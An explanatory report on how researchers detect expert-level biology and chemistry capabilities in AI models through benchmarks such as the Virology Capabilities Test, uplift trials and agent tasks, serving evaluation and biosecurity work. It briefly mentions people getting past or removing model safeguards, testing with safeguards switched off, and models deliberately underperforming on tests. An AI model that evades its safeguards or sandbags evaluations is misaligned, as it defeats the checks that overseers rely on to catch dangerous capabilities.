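# Dangerous capabilities in generative AI and how to detect them early: expert-level biology and chemistry

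## Dangerous capabilities and why biology and chemistry come first

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from data and uses them to produce new content, such as text, images or audio. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which learn mostly from text. Biological design models instead learn from the sequences or structures of proteins and genomes, and propose new ones. Scientists use both to look for drugs, plan experiments and work out why an experiment failed. Some of that help would be just as useful to someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. Since about 2022, researchers, AI companies and governments have been trying to measure how useful it would be.

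### Basic terms

A *dangerous capability* is something an AI system can do that could substantially help cause large-scale harm, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Software that could shut down a city's power grid would have one even if only the grid's own engineers used it, to check for weak points. An impressive skill is not necessarily dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a skill as dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. The guide describes a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the rungs of the ladder are that actor's money, expertise, materials, staff and equipment. A model can add rungs, and how much they matter depends on how many the actor already had and how many are still missing.

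Most of these abilities are *dual use*, meaning the same knowledge has both good and bad uses, as a locksmith's manual can help both a locksmith and a burglar.

*Uplift* is how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than with only the other resources they have, usually the internet. Suppose beginners are baking bread. If four in ten loaves rise when the bakers can only search the web, and seven in ten rise when they can also ask a chatbot, the chatbot has given them uplift. If the same share rises either way, it has given them none, even if its advice sounds good.

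Bread also illustrates *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that is hard to write down and that people normally learn by doing. An experienced baker can feel when dough has had enough kneading. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) mentions laboratory examples, such as the subtle visual cues that show a scientist how a reaction is going and the steps that nobody wrote into the protocol. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, pointed out that AI should affect some kinds of tacit knowledge more than others. A chatbot can do little to teach the muscle memory of handling a pipette, but it may help more with undocumented tweaks that a person could put into words, and with problems that need several specialties at once, since a language model is trained on the literature of all of them.

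### Capability, willingness and risk

People discussing AI and weapons often conflate what a model can do, what it will do for a given user, and how much harm results. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 illustrates the difference between capability and willingness. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares an early version, which had few safety measures, with the version OpenAI released in March 2023. When testers asked for help with dangerous chemistry, the early version answered and the released version declined. The refusal came from safety training and doesn't show that the model had lost the underlying knowledge.

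To learn what a model can do, testers therefore need a version with its safeguards off, which is why Anthropic used one in its own trials. A model's willingness can also change after release while its capability stays the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, found that safeguards have improved but researchers still get past them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can remove its safeguards altogether.

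Risk depends on more than the model. Someone must want to do harm, obtain equipment and controlled materials, and carry out difficult procedures successfully. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* treats information as one "ingredient" among several and describes access to GPT-4 as "an insufficient condition" for acquiring biological or chemical weapons. Its testers did not estimate how likely anyone was to try. Similarly, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that someone must physically make and test a biological design generated by AI before anyone knows whether it is more than a theoretical prediction.

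A high test score is therefore not a direct measure of risk. Even if no AI-assisted attack has occurred, models may still be capable of assisting one.

### Why these two fields lead the list

Biological weapons get a somewhat surprising amount of attention, given that language models are generalists. Anthropic's review of the safety frameworks that leading developers had published by July 2025 found that all of them mentioned biological risk. Several developers now treat their strongest models as possibly able to help a novice toward a biological weapon.

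The main reason is the possible scale of harm. A virus that passes between people can spread far beyond its first target, while a chemical weapon does its damage roughly where it is released. Anthropic places the whole subject among low-probability, high-impact scenarios and acknowledges internal debate about how large the risk is. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security specialists, in which 70% believed that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. Their top concern was biology capable of causing a pandemic, ahead of chemical attack. These are opinions, so they are better evidence of how worried specialists are than of what AI can do.

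Biology is also hard to restrict because weapons knowledge overlaps with medicine. A scientist designing a vaccine may ask a chatbot how a virus evades immunity, and that question can look much like one from someone who intends harm. Developers who block too much take a useful tool away from legitimate researchers.

The 1925 Geneva Protocol and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention set legal limits, but attackers' lack of knowledge and practical skill also seems to have protected people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a lead scientist with a doctorate in virology, yet its biological weapons effort failed. Sandbrink attributes this partly to a basic misunderstanding and partly to laboratory work that the scientist could not get right, even with written protocols. The Soviet and Iraqi state programmes struggled to coordinate large teams in secret. If missing expertise was part of the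 barrier, a patient and knowledgeable AI assistant could lower it. Sandbrink adds that Aum failed for other reasons too, so it is unclear whether better advice would have changed the outcome. Anthropic argues that some material barriers have also fallen, because DNA synthesis is cheaper and laboratory supplies are more standardised.

Many experts are not convinced that a lack of expertise is what holds novices back, and point to equipment, regulated materials and the difficulty of the work itself. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for more precise accounts of how a model would raise the risk of physical harm, and for experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions. This is more a request for better evidence than a dismissal of the concern, and it is a fair standard for later studies.

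An AI system can carry out a cyberattack entirely inside computers, so testers can watch it happen and developers can observe real attempts. In biology, by contrast, turning a good answer into a harmful result takes physical materials and laboratory work, and researchers have to infer much of what they cannot safely test. Chemistry also has physical barriers, and Bengio and colleagues found that developers' evaluations have given it less attention than biology. There is therefore less public evidence on chemistry, but that does not show that AI systems are safe in this area.

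### The novice and the trained group

Biological risk from AI involves two main worries. One is that a novice with little or no relevant training could recreate an existing threat. The other is that a trained and equipped group could do more than it otherwise would, perhaps creating something worse than any known threat. Sandbrink distinguished the two in 2023, linking the first to language models, which mostly spread existing knowledge to more people, and the second to biological design models, which mostly extend the limits of what skilled people can achieve. Sandbrink described these risks as still largely speculative at the time.

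The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security considers two harms most important to govern: making it easier to reintroduce dangerous viruses that are extinct or survive only in laboratories, and creating new variants or entirely new biological constructs that could start pandemics.

Evidence that AI helps experts can be nearly useless for judging whether it helps novices, and vice versa. In August 2026 researchers reported that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. They made and tested nearly 300 designs, of which 16 worked. CSIS observes that the project needed expert researchers, specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. The project advanced what a skilled team can do, but it gives little reason to think that a novice could do anything similar. Conversely, a chatbot that explains undergraduate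 laboratory technique could help a novice a good deal and a professional not at all.

This division is now less clear because some AI *agents*, systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as code and web search, can operate biological design models on a user's behalf. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's safety consortium, says such combinations could make biological capabilities both more accessible and more sophisticated. Bengio and colleagues report that there is little research on how far easier interfaces help novices, and that it is still disputed whether AI mainly helps beginners or people who already have the expertise.

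### How the concern arose, 2022–2023

The demonstration that drew wide attention to the problem involved chemistry software, not a chatbot. A small drug-discovery company in Raleigh, North Carolina, was invited to speak at a conference on chemical and biological weapons. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, began to wonder what would happen if their software, which normally used toxicity data to avoid toxic molecules, looked for them instead.

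When they tried it, the software produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical warfare agents and new structures that it predicted to be even more toxic. The researchers published the result in 2022 as a warning and withheld the operational detail. "We were naive in thinking about the potential misuse of our trade," they wrote, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*.

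Nobody synthesised or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-design methods, notes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a system, but not whether the new structures were toxic. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the prospect of AI-invented chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already has enough chemical agents. The remark has some force, because a list of predicted molecules does little to help someone who cannot make the known ones.

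Language models entered the discussion with GPT-4. From August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts in chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk and other fields to probe the model before release. Some of them put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* records that GPT-4 shortened the research, sometimes by several hours, without a loss of accuracy, and that its information would be most likely to help people without formal scientific training. It also records that many answers were vague, impractical or wrong, and that longer answers contained more errors. In a separate exercise, a tester connected GPT-4 to chemistry software and had it search for alternatives to an ordinary leukaemia drug. This was an early sign that a model can do more with tools than alone.

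Outside reactions were mixed. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who tested the model for about ten hours, said, "I didn't think it was that scary" (Gaulkin, 2023, *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do...*). John Burden, a Cambridge researcher who was not a tester, doubted that research was the biggest obstacle to acquiring such weapons but worried about the time saved. Neither view rested on a controlled trial. The testing compared research speed and did not show whether a novice would succeed at anything.

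These two early episodes showed that the question was worth asking, but GPT-4's errors are a poor guide to models released three years later.

### Why early detection matters

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March, which left about seven months for testing. Developers now release models every few months, and capabilities can improve a lot between releases. Within a year, Anthropic's Claude models went from scoring below specialist virologists on one troubleshooting test to scoring comfortably above them. Bengio and colleagues note that major legislation usually takes years.

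Testing before release can also miss capabilities, because some emerge unexpectedly during training and others appear only with good *elicitation*, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. Bengio and colleagues cite reports from cybersecurity in which outsiders built better tools around a model and got better performance from it than the pre-release tests had found. Specialists have also not been good at predicting what comes next. "We're constantly surprised," the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), arguing for preparing for the worst cases even when nobody can say when they will happen.

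Discovering a dangerous capability late is most serious when the model is open-weight. A company that runs its own model can add a filter or withdraw access, but nobody can recall every copy of a model once people have downloaded its parameters. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists the reversibility of a release among the factors that should affect when developers test. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year. If that gap holds, a dangerous capability in a closed model gives everyone else some months of warning before a model with a similar capability is free to download.

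An analysis summarised in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The tools with more potential for misuse were no harder to obtain than the rest.

Even so, not every early alarm is a good one. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too soon may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive proof may leave people exposed. Early evidence is valuable to the extent that it eases this dilemma.

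### Kinds of evidence

Researchers cannot responsibly ask volunteers to make a weapon, because of laws, treaties and the danger of publishing the results. They instead measure related skills, often using harmless tasks such as growing low-risk bacteria. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists uplift studies and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk among the priorities for this field. Uplift studies are expensive, and developers may have replaced the model by the time the results come out. Question tests are much easier to repeat on each new model, but they are a less direct measure of the harm that people care about.

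| Kind of evidence | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Question tests scored against human experts | Does the model know what trained specialists know? |
| Tasks that AI systems carry out themselves | Can the system do multi-step work, beyond answering questions about it? |
| Desk trials | Do people with the model write better plans or answers than people with only the internet? |
| Laboratory trials | Do novices with the model succeed more often with real biological material? |
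| Expert probing and outside testing before release | What can specialists get out of the model when they look for trouble, and do its safeguards hold? |
| Misuse records from deployed systems | Is anyone trying to use the model this way? |
| Trend lines and forecasts | How soon might the next capability arrive? |

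## Question tests scored against human experts

Most benchmarks in this field are exams with a fixed set of questions, an answer key and a rule for awarding marks. Testers give the same questions to models and to trained specialists, whose scores form the expert baseline. Developers rely heavily on these exams. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined what eight AI companies had published and found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

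### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

The best-known of these exams is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention, published it in 2025 with the Center for AI Safety. VCT questions describe an experiment, often with an image, and the test-taker has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. This is closer to the help one scientist gives another in the lab than the factual questions in many earlier biology exams.

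According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions for the test, based on their own laboratory work. (AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* puts the number of virologists at 57.) The team recruited many of them at a virology conference. Each had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was nearly six years. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions by searching the web, and the team dropped any that the non-experts could solve. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The team concentrated on methods with dual-use potential and excluded general laboratory technique and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

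The web-search filter makes VCT more relevant to uplift, because a model adds little by answering questions that a layperson could answer with a search engine.

Virology is a broad field, and someone who has spent a career on one technique may know little about another. SecureBio therefore asked its experts to name their areas of competence and gave each of them a matching subset of the questions. The experts also had internet access, but they still averaged only 22.1%.

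That figure is less alarming for virology than it looks because of how the test is marked. Ho and Berg describe three formats for VCT questions: pick the one correct answer, write an answer that a grader marks against a rubric, or select every correct statement from a list. SecureBio recommends the third and used it for the expert baseline. To get the mark in that format, the test-taker must select all the correct statements and no incorrect ones.

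This makes guessing almost useless. A question with *k* true-or-false statements has 2^*k* possible sets of answers, and only one is fully right. A random guess succeeds once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten, compared with once in four on an ordinary multiple-choice question with four options.

All-or-nothing marking also gives no credit to people who nearly know the answer. Suppose a question has five statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 74% of the time. If the errors are independent, the virologist will get all five right about 22% of the time (0.74^5). Someone who judges each statement correctly 91% of the time would get full marks about 62% of the time. This is only an illustration, since real questions vary and real errors are not independent. Still, a specialist can score 22% while knowing a good deal, and a moderate advantage on each statement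 can produce a much larger gap in the final score.

### Results from 2024 to late 2026

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert on VCT. The test did not exist yet, so SecureBio discovered this only when it tested older models the following year. By then, OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, 43.8% on the full test. To compare o3 fairly with the virologists, SecureBio also scored it on each virologist's subset of questions, and it outscored 94% of them.

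| Model | VCT score | Compared with the experts tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75th percentile |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 37.6% | 81st percentile |
| o3 (2025) | 43.8% | Above 94% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version (April 2026) | 52.0% | Above all of them |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | About 54% | Above all of them |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | About 61% | Far above the median |

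The latest score comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which gives the expert baseline as 21.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored roughly three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is close to it at the top of the chart. Three points is about ten of the test's 322 questions, so the long rise in scores since 2024 is much better established than the order of the current leaders.

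SecureBio has three further exams, which test different parts of biology:

- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers methods that a panel of experts considered essential in any molecular biology laboratory.
- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work on a few human pathogens that a panel considered especially worrying for misuse.
- World-Class Biology (WCB) has 96 questions on rare knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold. Models write free-form answers, and a rubric lists what a good answer must and must not contain.

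According to SecureBio, the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on MBCT, 64.7% on HPCT and 53.2% on WCB, beating every expert on all three tests except one who had answered only two WCB questions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* recorded scores of about 60% on MBCT and 68% on WCB for that model. GPT-6.2 Astra improved modestly on HPCT but scored lower on MBCT and WCB, though it stayed far above the median expert on every test. SecureBio described the changes as mixed and saw no distinct step up in biological capability.

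A small fall in score means little, because the version tested, or the way testers run it, can evidently change a score by several points. SecureBio put GPT-5.6 Sol's WCB score about nine points above GPT-5.5's, which implies roughly 59% for GPT-5.5, but the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 had scored 53%.

### Broader tests and saturation

VCT is deliberately narrow, while LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse released in 2024, covers much more of a biologist's work: finding papers, reading figures, looking things up in databases, handling DNA sequences and spotting mistakes in laboratory protocols. It was not designed to measure danger. Ho and Berg also doubt that its protocol questions are realistic, because LAB-Bench inserts errors into published protocols, and someone with bad intentions could read the correct versions instead.

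Models have since reached near-perfect or better-than-human scores on several parts of LAB-Bench. In response, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) built *LABBench2*, a harder set of more than 1,900 tasks that drops most of the multiple-choice options and is more like real work. Some tasks, for example, require a model to find the right paper and then the right figure, which LAB-Bench would have supplied. The same models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on LAB-Bench, so a large part of their earlier success had depended on how it presented its problems.

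The third widely used exam is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which experts wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. Because a public exam about weapons could itself spread dangerous knowledge, its developers asked about the precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous information, and removed sensitive and export-controlled material. Ho and Berg find that many of the questions resemble a science quiz, possibly because the developers also wanted the exam to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge.

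Even open-weight models do well on it. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares four of them on the 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions:

| Open-weight model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% |
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 64.6% |

None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, which probably know at least as much. The margins of error, about two points in biology and more than four in chemistry, are too large to rank the top two models in either subject.

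These are also among the few public scores for chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons. Laurent and colleagues mention two other chemistry exams, ChemBench, which covers general chemistry, and RxnBench, which tests understanding of reactions described in scientific papers. General science exams also include chemistry. One is GPQA, whose PhD-level authors tried to write questions that a web search would not answer. *FrontierScience* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA in November 2023, against an expert baseline of 70%, and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. Leading models therefore probably know a great deal of chemistry. The scores are weaker evidence about practical troubleshooting, and chemistry has no well-established public equivalent of VCT.

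A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them, regardless of how experts score. GPQA is close to that point. Ho and Berg considered WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated by June 2025, although the chemistry scores above still leave some room for improvement. VCT, at 61%, is not saturated. Anthropic called it saturated in 2025 because its model had passed the expert baseline, but Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was under 44%.

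The highest achievable score may be below 100%. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently gave answers that differed from the answer key, and the key may be wrong on some of them. As scores rise, such questions could make up a growing share of the answers marked wrong.

RAND, an American research organisation, has approached the problem by looking at individual questions. Ho and Berg counted more than 30 language models across its analyses by mid-2025. More recently, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker together with the properties of each question. In one common version, the probability of a correct answer is

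1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Take *a* = 1. A model whose ability is four units above the difficulty of a question answers correctly 98% of the time, and a model one unit better does so 99% of the time. The question barely distinguishes them. On a question whose difficulty equals the first model's ability, the two would score 50% and 73%.

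Ellison and colleagues found that many biology tasks are no longer informative in this way. A group of harder tasks still separates the models, and recent gains are concentrated there. They consider those tasks relevant, in theory, to real-world risk, so flat average scores on older exams could hide the progress that matters most.

Test makers have responded with harder exams. *FrontierScience* has hundreds of new questions in physics, chemistry and biology, some written by medallists from international science olympiads. In OpenAI's *LifeSciBench* (2026), models must make a recommendation from incomplete or ambiguous evidence and justify it, and graders mark the answer against a rubric for each task.

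### Possible flaws in a high score

A model can get full marks on an exam from memory if the questions and answers were in its training data, which includes enormous amounts of public text. This problem, called contamination, is a particular worry for public exams such as WMDP. It is less likely to explain the results in virology and molecular biology, because models also beat the experts on MBCT, HPCT and WCB, which Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, list as non-public. Keeping tests private is imperfect protection, because SecureBio licenses its evaluations to several developers and relies on those developers to keep the questions out of training data.

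Multiple-choice exams can also give the answer away, for instance when the right option is longer or more carefully worded than the others. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) gave three models the answer options from WMDP's biology section without the questions. All three picked the correct option for the same 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 32%. If each had guessed independently among four options, all three would have been right on only about 20.

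Shortcuts on that scale inflate WMDP scores but do not fully account for them. Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4%, or about 1,100 correct answers. Even if it got all 405 suspect questions right, it must also have answered about 695 of the other 868 (80%) correctly.

VCT allows a more direct check because SecureBio wrote an updated version, VCT-v2, that is more resistant to shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions. Its score would probably have dropped noticeably on VCT-v2 if it had relied heavily on clues in the original's wording.

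Safety training leads many models to refuse questions about pathogens, and an ordinary score would count each refusal as a wrong answer. Testers measuring what a model can do therefore often report a refusal-corrected score, which counts only the questions the model answered. The correction makes little difference when refusals are rare. The pre-release GPT-5.5 refused no questions on VCT, so its 52.0% score covers the whole test.

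When refusals are common, the corrected score can be close to meaningless. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on HPCT after correction, but it had refused more than 90% of the questions. If a model refuses 90 questions out of 100 and gets seven of the other ten right, its corrected score is 70%, but its score with no refusals could be anything from 7% to 97%. With 35% refused, which was GPT-5.4's rate on HPCT, a corrected score of 70% would leave a range from about 46% to 81%. SecureBio marks models with many refusals on its charts, and those results deserve much less weight.

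A refusal-corrected score also does not show how much help a member of the public would get. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 61% with its biological classifiers (separate models that block dangerous requests) switched off.

The human scores have their own weaknesses. Experts usually answer only some of the questions, so an individual's score can depend heavily on luck, as with the person who answered two. A time limit or fatigue can also lower a person's score without affecting a model's. A human baseline is much easier to interpret when testers publish how long people had, how many questions each person answered and what help they could use.

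SecureBio's expert baseline comes from virologists answering individually, whereas its answer key records what a few virologists agreed on after review. SecureBio suggests that models do well because their training text contains the combined knowledge of the field, a kind of "wisdom of the crowd". In a real laboratory, a virologist with a failed experiment would show the results to several colleagues. It's therefore fair to conclude that models beat individual specialists at this kind of question, but a stretch to conclude that they beat a good laboratory group.

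Two scores with the same label may not be comparable. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined reports from three developers. All three included some variant of VCT but gave different details about it. OpenAI has used its own open-ended version of LAB-Bench's protocol questions, which were originally multiple-choice. SecureBio now tests models from nine companies with identical settings and publishes the results on a dashboard, partly to show when a benchmark has saturated. The dashboard is better for comparing models than figures from separate company reports.

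### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

Ho and Berg argue that even if a score survives all these checks, and the model really does know more practical virology than the specialists, the score is still ambiguous evidence about weapons. On their view, a low score can rule out danger, because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge can hardly teach it to anyone. But a high score does not show that a novice could succeed, since the novice would also need equipment, materials and practical skill.

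Suppose that any model able to give a novice serious help would certainly pass a given test, and that a model unable to do so would pass with probability *q*. Failing the test then rules out serious help, and passing multiplies the odds that the model can give it by 1/*q*. If the test is easy and *q* is 0.9, the odds rise by only about 11%, but if it is hard and *q* is 0.25, they quadruple. Nobody knows *q* for any of these exams, but passing a hard, relevant test is clearly stronger evidence than passing an easy one. Ho and Berg consider VCT substantially more informative than LAB-Bench or WMDP because it tests tacit knowledge that would matter in practice, though they remain sceptical of inferring uplift from it alone.

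A low score rules out danger only if the model was not deliberately underperforming, the testers elicited its best performance, and the test covered the relevant knowledge.

Leading models have now passed these exams, so the exams no longer offer much reassurance. This affected a decision in 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. The company had clearly ruled out that earlier models could help a novice make a weapon. It said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model could give such help. Ho and Berg thought the precaution largely justified, even though they did not think the evaluations provided strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to build bioweapons.

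Written exams cannot test physical skill or access to a laboratory, so some sceptics would put little weight on them. Ho and Berg accept that existing evaluations mostly miss both, but they suspect the objection about physical skill is somewhat overstated, because virologists do not seem to treat hands-on skill as clearly more important than the other barriers. VCT is also meant to measure the tacit knowledge that people can put into words. Quite a lot of people already have access to a laboratory.

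SecureBio concedes that VCT does not measure hazard as such, because it covers standard techniques researchers use every day for beneficial work. It claims only that models can give specialised troubleshooting advice that normally requires years of training, and that the same ability would apply to more worrying methods. Mueller and Donoughe call the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question and made it a priority for 2026. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also describes the implications of rising scores for society as unclear.

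SecureBio disputes one objection, that a person must already be an expert to ask such detailed questions. It accepts that this is partly true, but argues that tutorials, manuals and chatbots can take a beginner to the point where an experiment fails, and that VCT consists of problems that virologists think people are likely to get stuck on without experienced guidance. This is plausible, but it assumes that the beginner can carry out the earlier steps, notice the failure and describe it accurately. In an exam, the problem has already been described clearly by someone who knows which details matter.

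VCT also measures only single-turn conversations, and SecureBio researcher Cai (2025) acknowledges in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that this makes it "pretty limited". A model reads one question and gives one answer, without having to plan a long piece of work, use software or recover from its own mistakes.

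## Tasks that AI systems carry out themselves

Tests of AI agents measure how much of a research project a model can do without a person taking over, from planning the work to deciding what to do with the result.

### How an agent test works

In an agent test, the model receives a goal and a set of tools, then works in a loop, taking a step and using the result to choose the next one. A program called a harness runs the loop and connects the model to its tools. The score is based on the final product, which may be a working program, a DNA design or a plan for an experiment. The same model can score higher or lower in a different harness, so the score measures the model and harness together.

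Small errors matter more in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. If it notices and repairs half of its mistakes, it will succeed about 60% of the time.

Testers mostly use harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones. An AI system that succeeds at the harmless task should also succeed at the dangerous one if the two are hard for the same reasons. It may not if the dangerous task has some extra difficulty, such as an organism that is hard to keep alive or a material that suppliers restrict. A system that fails the harmless task may still be able to do the dangerous one, because the harmless task can be the harder of the two.

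### Planning DNA work and programming a robot

SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares AI agents with PhD biologists who had at least a year of experience in molecular biology and two years of coding experience. The comparison uses SecureBio's Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench), which covers three steps in assembling viral DNA. In one task, the agent plans how to order a long DNA sequence as shorter pieces that will join up correctly. In another, it writes code for a liquid-handling robot, a machine that measures and mixes small volumes. The third task concerns the checks that DNA companies run on orders. The models did worse on this task because it has no published procedure and needs more creativity.

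Every model tested still beat the median expert on all three tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 planned the DNA pieces perfectly in every run, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did equally well with the robot code. SecureBio thinks this is partly because papers and manuals describe both tasks in detail.

Part of the gap with the PhD biologists reflects skill in programming more than in biology. All three tasks required programming in Python, and the experts fell behind most consistently on coding. Their scores also varied a lot, which may partly reflect how hard each person tried. The gap is still relevant to misuse, because a biologist who programs badly could give this work to an agent.

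In June 2025, SecureBio tested the robot code in a laboratory, using OpenAI's o4-mini-high. A human assistant gave the model the assembly kit's instructions, the positions of the materials and webcam photographs of the robot, and passed error messages back to it until the code ran. Sequencing confirmed that all three attempts produced correctly assembled DNA. That is a good result, but a method that works only half the time would also succeed in all three attempts one time in eight.

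These skills probably carry over to harmful work, because planning DNA pieces and programming a robot are much the same work whatever the DNA encodes. SecureBio says the test covers a narrow slice of the path to a bioweapon and leaves out many technical and logistical barriers. It does not conclude that AI has definitively made bioweapons easier to develop.

### Rebuilding biological software

In ReproBAIT, another SecureBio benchmark, an agent receives the scientific papers that describe a biological AI tool and has to rebuild the tool on its own. The score is the rebuilt tool's performance as a percentage of the original's. SecureBio found that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, so in some cases the rebuilt tool outperformed the original. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 82% on average. These results do not establish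 how much the newer model improved, because one is a range and the other is an average.

The low end of that range may be less impressive than it looks. If a published tool answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, a copy with 77.9% of that accuracy would be right about 62% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the copy would have lost more than half of the tool's advantage over guessing. A score that corrects for guessing would avoid this problem.

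ReproBAIT is relevant to misuse because a developer might publish a paper about a sensitive tool but keep the tool itself private. Keeping it private gives less protection if an agent can rebuild it from the paper. But a rebuilt tool also needs training data and computing power. If the developer withheld the data too, the agent's task would be harder, and success with openly published tools might not carry over to that case.

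SecureBio also tested GPT-5.6 Sol on ABLE, a protein-design workflow in which an agent finds a protein's structure, generates new sequences and checks the designs. The model got the best results so far on every task it attempted, but it refused the highest-level planning steps, so the test did not measure how well it could have planned the work.

### Choosing the next experiment

ABC-Bench and ReproBAIT both start after a person has decided what to make. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested agents on the decision itself. The benchmark is separate from FutureHouse's LAB-Bench. Gamow Labs, the researchers' company, built 20 tasks from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. The agent sees the records available when the laboratory had to make a decision, and must commit to the next step. Graders mark its work against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what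 the laboratory decided.

| Agent | Average share of criteria passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.8% | 34–48% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.5% | 33–49% |
| Grok 4.7 | 29.6% | 23–37% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 28.2% | 23–34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.4% | 13–24% |

The agents were much better at interpreting old experiments than at choosing new ones. They passed 47% of the criteria that involved identifying what something was, but only 21% of those that involved choosing, committing or ranking. No agent passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

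Lack of knowledge does not seem to be the main problem. Reilly and colleagues selected five decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, pointing GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had. The model then got all five right. In one drug study, the added sentence advised giving the top rank to the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander, and the score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20. The team ran each test only once, and whoever wrote the hints knew which evidence the agent had missed.

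An experienced scientist might supply a hint like that without thinking about it, while a novice probably would not know one was needed. Weak judgement in the model may therefore limit novices more than it limits trained groups. SecureBio's specialists had a similar experience with GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave "meaningful expert uplift on dual-use tasks" even though they had to compensate for its limited judgement and perspective.

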